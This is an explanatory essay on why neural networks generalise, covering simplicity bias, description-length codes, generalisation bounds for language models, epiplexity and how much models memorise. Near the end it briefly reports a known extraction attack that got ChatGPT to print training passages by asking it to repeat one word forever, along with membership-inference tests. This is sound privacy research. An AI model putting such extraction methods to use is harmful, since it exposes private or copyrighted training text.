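Guessing a label would be right 10 per cent of the time, so with 600 images the network's design and the data account for most of the accuracy, and gradient descent adds the rest. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8 to 13 points between 300 and 600 images. Across all the networks it was still between 5 and 14 points at 600 images, and these experiments can't show whether it would disappear with millions of images.

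*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem that supports the volume hypothesis. The theorem concerns a network with W neurons in each of D layers, whose weights are picked at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, with w neurons in each of d layers, can produce the correct answers, the larger network's error on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

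This is because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. Only the connections leading into its w neurons in each layer need particular values, mainly to block input from the other neurons. Those other neurons can compute anything, as long as they don't affect the output. If W is 1,000 and w is 10, about 99 per cent of the weights are free, so this one good function takes up a huge volume of weight space. The theorem still needs a lot of data. With D at 10 and d at 3, wdWD is 300,000, and the limit is informative only for training sets well above that size. That can still be far fewer examples than the large network has weights, which is about 9 million. Madhow and Wang show that a version of the result holds even if some of the training labels are wrong and the network has to fit them anyway.

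The theorem sets an upper limit on the error and doesn't show that guessing is as good as gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that guessing is sometimes worse in matrix factorisation, a simplified model where the "network" is a product of several tables of numbers. Guessing generalises better as this model gets deeper, but as it gets wider, guessing generalises worse and is inferior to gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues found the reverse for width, since their wider networks had better typical fits.

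Both accounts are probably partly true. A network's design makes good functions common among those that fit the training data, and gradient descent improves on the typical one, especially when data are scarce. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. Gradient descent is also necessary in practice, since no one could find a working language model by guessing its weights.

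### Why should simple functions be correct?

Simplicity bias helps only if the correct function is simple. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a program has learned 64 of the 128 rows and predicts the rest. Exactly half of the possible tables match any prediction it makes about an unseen row. Averaged over all tables, every method is therefore right 50 per cent of the time on unseen rows, so the simplicity-biased network does no better than a program that picks at random or one biased towards complexity.

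Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem averages over the wrong set of problems. Almost all possible tables are incompressible, so the theorem mostly describes problems in which the known rows contain no information about the others. To test whether real data are like this, they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and included the bits needed to store the network in the total. For CIFAR10 and most of the ordinary data tables they tried, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels, which is practically impossible for random labels.

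Goldblum and colleagues also took data tables on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the entries of each row as the pixels of an image, and used these images to train a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the images lacked locality and symmetry, the properties that make photographs compact. The network still generalised well. The researchers conclude that very different kinds of real data share a general simplicity that networks can exploit.

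Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that this kind of explanation relies too much on the word "simplicity". Classical learning theory has theorems about simple classes of functions. They show that if training can choose only from a small enough class, performance on the training data reliably predicts performance on new data, whatever the world is like. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

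The choice of programming language is a problem for the small experiments. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by a constant that is small relative to a long string but can be larger than a 128-bit table. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so all these experiments rely on substitute measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several others, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a table and how often changing an input bit changes the output. All of them correlated with probability, so the result doesn't depend on one measure, though the measures sometimes disagreed about particular tables.

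The main objection also seems right. Madhow and Wang's theorem, published two months later, connects a kind of simplicity to generalisation, but it assumes that a small network can produce the correct answers. This assumption is about the world, and the evidence for it is empirical. Goldblum and colleagues provide some of that evidence, and the physical arguments of Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect the assumption to hold.

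### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A bias towards simple functions can also lead to the wrong function. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. "Green at the bottom" is a simpler rule than anything about the shape of a cow, and it fits the training data just as well. A network that learns this rule will do well on test photographs from the same source and fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The results above don't rule it out, because they all concern new inputs from the same source as the training data.

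*Wormhole Dynamics* describes an experiment in which networks could learn different rules for classifying artificial data. One input feature separated the two classes with a single cut, and another needed several. The networks relied on the first feature even when the second separated the classes by a wider gap and would have been safer to use.

Whether the bias helps therefore depends on the task. Teney and colleagues (2025), cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, trace the bias to ReLU, the curve that most modern networks use in their neurons. They found the bias close to ideal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from data tables. This doesn't contradict the airline experiment, because a network can generalise well on such tables and still do worse than one with a more suitable bias.

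Networks can also learn shortcuts because a rule that is short as a program can be hard for a network to implement. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it can't directly run a procedure that needs more steps as the input gets longer. They cite research in which transformers trained on such problems learned shortcuts that generalised poorly. A program for these problems may take only a few lines, as it does for parity, but simplicity bias favours functions that many settings of the weights can produce.

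## How is the information in a trained network measured, and does compactness explain generalisation?

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, so specifying one setting takes more bits than specifying the function. In a layer of 512 neurons, we can reorder the neurons, along with their connections, in about 10^1,166 ways without changing any output. Recording which order a network uses takes about 3,900 bits, none of which describe what it learned.

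That is little compared with the 4 million bits in the weights between two such layers. Most of the excess comes from weights whose exact values barely matter, and rounding removes only some of it. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. A short file could hold those examples and the instructions for repeating the training, but the rounded weights would still take up at least one bit each. The number of parameters therefore sets only an upper limit on the information in a network, and the actual amount is often far lower.

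### Two ways to charge for a model

A better measure asks how many bits it takes to send the data to someone who doesn't have them. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model H and then sends the data X with the help of its predictions. The total is

L(X) = L(H) + log₂ 1/P(X | H)

where L(H) is the length of the model's description and P(X | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data.

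Suppose a weather station has recorded 900 dry days and 100 wet ones. Listing each day as dry or wet takes 1,000 bits. The simplest useful model is a single number, the probability of a dry day, and the sender has to decide how precisely to state it.

| Stated probability of a dry day | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, agreed in advance | 0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
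| 0.875 | 2 | 473.4 | 475.4 |
| 0.891 | 5 | 469.7 | 474.7 |
| 0.900 | 16 | 469.0 | 485.0 |

The 16-bit number gives the best predictions but a longer message than the 2-bit one. A thousand days of data are barely enough to distinguish a probability of 0.89 from one of 0.90, so the extra digits add more bits to the message than they save in encoding the data. In general, the best precision for one such number is about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations, which is 5 bits here.

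The other method, called prequential or sequential coding, never sends a model. Sender and receiver agree on a rule for learning from the days already sent, such as

probability of a dry day = (dry days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2)

The first day takes 1 bit to encode, because the rule starts with a probability of one half. If that day was dry, the probability of another dry day rises to two thirds, so a second dry day takes 0.58 bits. A third dry day takes 0.42 bits. The whole record takes 474.4 bits, whatever order the days come in, which is almost the same as the best two-part code.

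For a neural network, training replaces the rule. The sender and receiver start with the same random network. The sender encodes a batch of text using the network's current predictions, and both train on that batch before moving to the next. The total length is the sum of the network's losses during training, where the loss is the number of bits needed to encode each token using the network's predictions. This is the area under the curve of loss against tokens.

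That total covers the data as well as the model. To isolate the model's share, researchers often subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data using the final network. In the weather example this leaves 474.4 − 469.0 = 5.4 bits, close to the 5 bits that the best two-part code used for the probability. Qiu and colleagues warn that for networks the subtraction is only an estimate, because it doesn't provide a way to rebuild the network from that many bits.

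### Language models as text compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models to compress files. They turned the models' predictions into bits by arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it repeatedly. If the first letter has a probability of 0.45, the interval shrinks to a length of 0.45. If the next has a probability of 0.6, it shrinks to 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The final length is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number inside the interval takes about log₂(1/length) bits. A receiver with the same network can retrace the steps to recover the file.

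They tried this on 1 GB of Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first without and then with the size of the compressor, which for a network is two bytes per parameter. Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs.

| Compressor | Compressed data only | Including the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
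| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Including the network's own size in the compressed size reverses the ranking. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, goes from best to worst because its 140 GB of weights are far larger than the file being compressed, and the 3.2-million-parameter network comes out best. Compressing Chinchilla's weights wouldn't help much, since gzip reduced those of a smaller transformer only to 92.2 per cent of their original size.

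The result depends on file size. If the compression rates stayed the same, Chinchilla would overtake gzip at about 580 GB and overtake the small transformer at about 1.6 TB. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern among small transformers, where the best network size differed for each dataset size. They also point out that a sequential code would count the training program towards the compressed size instead of the weights, though the sender and receiver would then both have to train the network.

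Compression figures that leave out the network's size are still informative. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed patches of greyscale photographs to 48.0 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4 and 16.4.) PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5 and 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla had almost certainly not stored these files, so it must have picked up the patterns in each one from the part it had already processed. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both the photographs and the speech. Chinchilla's score on Wikipedia is harder to interpret, because its training text included Wikipedia and some of the compression may be recall.

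### Paying only for what the network doesn't know yet

A sequential code for a language model is usually far too long to be a good measure of the model. Qiu and colleagues split its expected length into two sums:

Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ KL(P* ‖ Pₜ)

H(Xₜ) is the entropy of the batch at step t, the average number of bits even a perfect predictor would need to encode it. KL(P* ‖ Pₜ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed because the network's predictions Pₜ differ from the true probabilities P*. The sum of the entropies keeps growing even after the network has stopped learning. In the weather example, it accounts for 469 of the 474.4 bits.

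Their alternative, requential coding, exploits the fact that a network doesn't need one particular batch of text to learn from. Another batch of the same kind will do. The code works as follows:

1. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of a network, the student, and the same random number generator. Both can therefore produce the same numbered list of batches written by the student.
2. The sender also has a teacher, a network that trains on real data and stays slightly ahead of the student.
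3. The sender chooses a batch from the list by a rule that makes the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number.
4. Both sides train the student on that batch and repeat.

The number takes about KL(Q ‖ P) bits to send, plus a small overhead, where Q is the teacher and P is the student. If the teacher puts the chance of a dry day at 0.90 and the student puts it at 0.89, KL(Q ‖ P) is less than a thousandth of a bit per day, whereas sending the actual weather takes 0.47 bits per day.

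Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Their code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than a sequential code, which was longer than the uncompressed weights. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter. This measures how much information a network took in during training, which is usually less than its capacity, the most it could store.

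Larger networks also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. They learn more from each batch, so the sender has less to transmit. But part of the saving comes from computation, because the receiver has to train the larger network to decode the message.

The method gives a code length for the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. This length can only grow during training, even if the network forgets what it learned earlier. Choosing the batches could take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the messages' lengths without sending them. Better choices of teacher would probably shorten the code further, so 1 bit per parameter is also an upper limit.

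### Measuring the freedom in the weights

We can also start from a finished network and ask how precisely we need to specify its weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by no more than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a small λ means that the weights have a lot of freedom.

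If a network has two weights and both matter, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller makes the area of good settings a hundred times smaller, so λ is 1. If only one weight matters, the good settings form a long valley, which the same change makes only ten times narrower, so λ is ½. For d weights that all matter independently, λ is d/2. The loss of a neural network has many valleys and more complicated shapes, so λ can be much lower than d/2.

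Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to description length. They proved that some two-part code has a redundancy of

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Redundancy is the number of bits a code uses beyond what someone who knew the true probabilities would need. Here n is the number of data points, m is a whole number that depends on the shape of the set of good settings, and O(1) is a term that stays bounded as n grows. Their code gives short code words to functions that fill a large volume of weight space, so it has the network's simplicity bias built in. The weather model has one parameter, so λ is ½ and the leading term is ½ log₂ 1,000, or 5.0 bits, which is close to the redundancy of both codes.

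The proof assumes independent data and a network that can match the true probabilities exactly. Language doesn't quite satisfy either assumption, so Urdshals and colleagues also tested the idea on real networks. A less formal argument told them what to expect from rounding. For a tolerance of ε, each of the d weights should need about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Separately, they estimated λ by letting the weights wander at random near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

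Over a long stretch of training, the two measurements fell almost on a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some of the copies. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the paper describes the line sometimes in bits and sometimes in levels. The test therefore supports the general relationship better than the exact formula. Urdshals and colleagues also tried factorisation, which replaces large tables of weights with products of smaller ones. Networks with a higher λ again tended to be harder to compress, but the relationship was less close than for rounding.

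The estimated λ rose during training, so the networks became harder to compress as they learned, as expected from the earlier comparison with an untrained network. The estimates depend on the settings of the random wandering, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. For now, λ is more useful for comparing networks than for measuring how many bits one contains.

### From a short description to a guarantee

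Why should a short description say anything about unseen data? Take a single function h, chosen before anyone has looked at the data, and test it on m independent examples. Let R̂ be its error rate on those examples and R its error rate on all inputs from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the test is misleading by more than t:

Pr(R > R̂ + t) ≤ e^(−2mt²)

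This argument fails when we use the examples to choose h, as training does. With enough functions to choose from, some will fit the examples by luck. We therefore need a limit that holds for every function at once.

To get one, give each function a code word of L(h) bits, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data, and allow the test of that function to mislead us with probability δ2^(−L(h)). The Kraft–McMillan inequality, which worked like a budget for code words earlier, says that the terms 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. The chance that any of the tests is misleading is then at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ2^(−L(h)) and solving for t gives

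R ≤ R̂ + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every function in the code, including the one that training found.

Suppose there are a million examples and δ is 1 per cent. If a function can be described in 10,000 bits, its true error rate is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error rate. At a million bits, the margin is 59 points. At 10 million, it is over 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless, or "vacuous".

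The margin in the formula depends only on the length of the description and the number of training examples, not on the size of the full lookup table, so the size gap doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs. The formula also correctly gives no guarantee for the networks that learned random labels for 50,000 photographs. The labels alone take about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them needs a description of about that length, and the margin is 107 points.

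Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The bound allows for this, since it holds for any language fixed in advance, but it is vacuous if the functions that fit the data have long descriptions in that language. A useful guarantee therefore still requires someone to choose a language that suits the world.

### Guarantees for language models

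*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this use of code length for neural networks to Zhou and colleagues (2019). Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues got the first useful guarantee for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They had to solve three problems. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so they counted whole documents as the examples. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so they mixed each prediction with a little uniform guessing, which rules out probabilities close to zero. The description of the network also had to be extremely short.

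To shorten it, they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, but let the weights change from their random starting values only in certain combinations, so that a short list of numbers described all the changes. They could then guarantee a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing evenly among all tokens, and that the network's first choice of token was wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time.

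This is a weak guarantee for a bad model. The compressed network often produced ungrammatical sentences, and its actual loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2. For ordinary GPT-2, the method could guarantee only a loss of at most 70.76 bits per token, which is far worse than guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the procedure for networks of up to 849 million parameters and got guarantees between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that this disproves the claim that larger models are simply better at repeating their training data. The evidence seems too thin for that conclusion, because the improvement over the smallest network is at most 0.17 bits and the guarantees for the first choice of token show no clear trend with size.

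*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) next counted tokens instead of documents. Its proof compares the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. These differences average out to zero even when the tokens depend on each other. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the model's description can be much longer, and the guarantees can cover ordinary models with rounded weights. The Llama 2 models below had about 2 bits per weight, and their guarantees used a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

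| Model | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These models write good text. The largest has the weakest guarantee in its family because its description is ten times as long as the smallest one's, even though larger models generally had lower training losses.

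Lotfi and colleagues also calculated guarantees for n-gram models. The guarantee was 10.5 bits with one previous token as context, but worsened to 15.3 with two and 22.4 with four, because the table of counts grew faster than its predictions improved. For GPT-2 networks restricted to the same contexts, the guarantee improved from 11.1 bits to 9.0 and then 7.9. This contrast is better evidence of learned structure than the size gap, which n-gram models share.

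In another experiment, they trained networks on number sequences and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The networks lost random sequences much sooner than sequences produced by short formulas, as we would expect if memorised facts take up more bits than general patterns.

The token-based guarantee applies only to new next tokens after passages that were already in the dataset, not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict from the passage, so a network can't do well just by remembering what came next. They also approximated the guaranteed quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But that comparison involves only a few models, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well.

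The requential code gives tighter guarantees because it doesn't use bits to specify every weight. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a description of 4 bits per parameter comes to 0.2 bits per training token, and one of 1 bit per parameter comes to 0.05. Qiu and colleagues report that their guarantees for models of up to about a billion parameters are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm. The guarantees also improved with scale, because the bits per parameter fell as the models grew. When the team trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass. After that, the description grew faster than the training loss fell, as we would expect from a network that is starting to memorise.

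Compactness explains generalisation in a limited sense. If a network has a low training loss and a description much shorter than its training data, it will almost certainly do well on new data from the same source. The bound doesn't explain why training finds such networks, and it doesn't cover data from a different source. The converse doesn't hold either, since a network may generalise well even if nobody has found a short description of it.

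### The AlphaZero puzzle

All these measures count bits and mostly ignore computing time, which makes it hard to see where the information in a network like AlphaZero's came from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person.

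By the standard definitions, a network trained from rules alone contains hardly any information. The Kolmogorov complexity of its weights is at most the combined length of the rules, the training program and the random seed, because running that program produces the weights. Their Shannon entropy is similarly low, since a deterministic calculation can't add information to its input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both definitions go wrong by assuming unlimited computation. Someone with only the rules and the training program would need thousands of hours on specialised processors to produce the weights.

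Their measure, epiplexity, puts a time limit on the two-part code. Among all programs P that finish within T steps, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its predictions. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is their time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with that much computing time.

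A repeated pattern has low entropy and low epiplexity. A truly random string has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than random guessing. The output of a good pseudorandom generator gets the same scores as a random string, because a learner with limited time can't find the short program that generated it.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and each takes just 8 bits to write down. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

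- Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little to learn.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was random as far as they were concerned.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they absorbed more structure as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the networks that wrote out the steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. The others didn't have enough computing power to do that and had to learn about the larger patterns that the rule produces.

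Chess may be similar. A short program could play perfectly by working through every possible continuation, but it would take far too long. A network that must choose a move quickly needs knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which takes many more bits to write down than the short program. On this view, AlphaZero's training used computing time to produce information that a player with less time can use.

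This seems a good solution to the puzzle, though Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. AlphaZero's parameter count can't replace that measurement, because parameter counts overstate the information in a network. The researchers' estimates for other data depend on the networks and training methods they tried, and a shorter program that is just as fast may exist.

With the same number of tokens from each source, they found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. They suggest that the higher epiplexity of text helps explain why training on it gives models such broadly useful abilities.

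Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a network will do well at any particular task, because it measures how much structure there is to learn, not whether that structure is useful. They trained some networks on chess games with the moves first and the final board last, and others with the board first, which makes the moves harder to predict. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, and after further training, the networks trained this way were clearly better at judging which side was winning but no better at solving chess puzzles.

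## How much of a language model's behaviour is recalled from its training text?

A language model can memorise only a small fraction of its training text, although for a large model that fraction can still amount to tens of thousands of books. This capacity is an upper limit on how much the model could recite. Other evidence so far suggests that only part of a model's behaviour is recalled, and that the proportion varies a lot from task to task.

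### Measuring capacity with random strings

Ordinary text is poor material for measuring capacity, because a network can predict much of it from general patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Nothing in a string helps to predict the rest of it, so a network can beat chance only by remembering. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of bits it has stored is

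NS log₂ V − C

where C is the number of bits it takes to encode the strings with the trained network's predictions. C is close to zero if the network has memorised everything, and equal to the first term if it has memorised nothing.

The networks had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. The overall estimate was 3.6 bits per parameter, with each parameter taking up 16 bits. Increasing the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the networks hardly used the extra digits for storage. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent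 may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

Other kinds of data give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits per parameter. They used invented biographies and counted only the facts, such as dates and places of birth. The network also has to learn the sentences around the facts, which take up parameters but aren't counted, and it has to store each fact in a form it can recall when the question is worded differently.

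Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer networks that had to learn random labels. Each example was a sequence of four tokens with a single label of about 7 bits. The network has to tell thousands of inputs apart, but only the labels count towards its measured capacity, whereas every token of a random string counts. This is probably the main reason for the lower figure, though the networks and the training also differed. Capacity therefore depends on what a network has to store, and 3.6 bits per parameter is best read as a figure for text repeated word for word.

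### The sum for Llama 3 8B

At 3.6 bits each, the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3 8B could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Its training text takes up 32 TB, nearly 9,000 times as much. Even at Shannon's rate of one bit per character, the text comes to about 7 TB, or 2,000 times the capacity. So even if the network stored nothing but text, in the most efficient form possible, it could hold about one token in 2,000. (This assumes that a figure measured on small networks also holds for one that is 400 times larger than the largest of them.)

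One token in 2,000 is still about 7 billion tokens, or more than 50,000 novels. The model could therefore have memorised any particular book, exam paper or answer, even though it cannot have memorised its training text as a whole. Storing a passage that appears a thousand times in the training text takes no more room than storing one that appears once. Websites copy famous texts and popular test questions most, so a model is most likely to have stored the things people are most likely to ask about.

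### A network with room to memorise may not do so

Song and Ye's main experiment tested what a network does when it could either memorise answers or learn a rule. They used division modulo a prime number p, where a/b is the number c such that c × b leaves the remainder a when divided by p. They trained networks on half of all pairs (a, b) and tested them on the other half. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training examples. Memorising their answers would take about 43,000 bits, which at 0.785 bits per parameter requires a network of 55,000 parameters.

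For this prime and several others, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right, including the unseen half, had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they had found something more compact than the list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the whole list but still learned the rule without memorising the answers first. Only even larger networks memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern known as grokking.

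Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. They timed memorisation separately, with random labels, and found that the number of passes through the data it takes is about

12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes and filling half takes about 3,100. A larger network has a smaller f for the same data, so it memorises faster. The size at which memorising becomes as fast as learning the rule roughly tracks the size at which grokking starts, though not exactly. The formula also predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would reliably memorise first, and none of the sizes they tried at 197 and 199 did.

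Large language models see most of their training text only a few times. If memorising competes with learning general patterns in these models, as it does in two-layer networks trained on arithmetic, training would favour general patterns for anything the text doesn't repeat. But a chatbot is very different from those small networks, and language has many details that can't be derived from a rule.

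### What happens when real text outgrows the network

Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements on real text from the web, again in pieces of 64 tokens. Here they had to separate memorisation from general knowledge of language. A model that continues "What is 2 to the power of 100?" correctly might have seen the answer, or might have worked it out. They therefore compared each trained network with a reference model that had learned from far more text of the same kind. For a piece of text x, the memorised information is

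log₂ 1/p_ref(x) − log₂ 1/max(p(x), p_ref(x))

where p is the probability that the trained network gives to the text, and p_ref is the reference model's. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained network needs only 50, the network has memorised 150 bits about it. If both find the passage equally easy, it has memorised nothing.

On small datasets, the networks memorised the text almost as they had memorised random strings, and they predicted new text poorly. Their predictions got worse as the amount of information in the data approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded that capacity, at roughly 100,000 pieces of text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The timing fits this explanation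 well, but they offer it as a theory and didn't test it separately.

They also tried to extract the training text from the networks. Given the first 32 tokens of each piece from a very small dataset, the networks completed all the pieces correctly. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell, then levelled off above zero, at the rate for text the networks had never seen. By then, all the successful completions came from ordinary prediction. A correct continuation therefore doesn't prove memorisation. Some text is easy to continue, such as a request to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times.

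A weaker test checks only whether a passage was in the training data, by measuring whether the network predicts it unusually well. This works more often than extraction. In some cases, the test scored 0.97 out of 1 when the networks couldn't complete a single passage. A formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that the test does no better than guessing on an average passage when a network has 100 or more training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

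These results apply to average passages in data without duplicates. Morris and colleagues carefully removed repeated passages, because leaving in even a few would have distorted the extraction rates. The text used to train commercial models contains far more repetition.

### What models recite

The usual test for recitation gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checks whether its most probable continuation matches the original. For example, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used 64 tokens as the beginning and the next 48 as the answer. At one bit per character, 48 tokens of English carry about 190 bits, so a model would not produce a typical passage of that length by luck.

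Models pass this test on some of their training text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models recite more, and that models recite more when a passage is repeated more often in the training data or the prompt is longer. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print thousands of passages from its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever, which it did for a while before producing other text. Merullo and colleagues cite research showing that verbatim passages from training data appear in a surprisingly large share of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

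Recitation in this strict sense is a lower limit on recall, because a model can reproduce a fact without reproducing a sentence. A looser measure is how often a model's prediction matches one based on simple counts of the training text. In 2024, Timothy Nguyen compared language models with collections of rules based on n-gram counts, including rules that skip or ignore particular tokens. The model's first choice of next token matched the rules' choice 79 per cent of the time on simple children's stories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia.

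These percentages overstate how closely a real n-gram program would match the model. For each passage, the comparison used the rule that came closest to the model's own prediction, and a real program would have to pick a rule without that help. Agreement also doesn't mean that the model works by counting, since any competent predictor will choose "America" after "the United States of". Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, so the fifth or third on which the model and the rules disagree probably contains most of the words that decide whether an answer is right. A model could therefore agree with n-gram counts on two tokens out of three and still depend on something else for nearly everything we'd want to ask it.

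### Which documents influence an answer

Another approach traces a model's answer back to the training documents that made it more likely. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the probability of an answer would have changed if a given document had carried slightly more weight in training. The study used two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens.

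For factual questions, the documents that most influenced the model's answer often contained that answer, and each question depended on a largely different set. For simple mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer or the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type, such as finding the slope of a line, and they often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code.

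This is what we would expect if models look up facts but learn general procedures for reasoning. The evidence is indirect, since nobody retrained the models without the documents to see whether the answers changed. The sample also covered only a small part of the training text, so answers to the reasoning questions could have been in documents outside it. But that would be true of the factual questions too, and the influential documents often contained the answers to those.

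### Separating memorised from general processing in the weights

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the same division inside the network. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a network's predictions get worse when its weights are shifted in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around memorised examples, because reciting a passage exactly depends on precise settings of certain weights.

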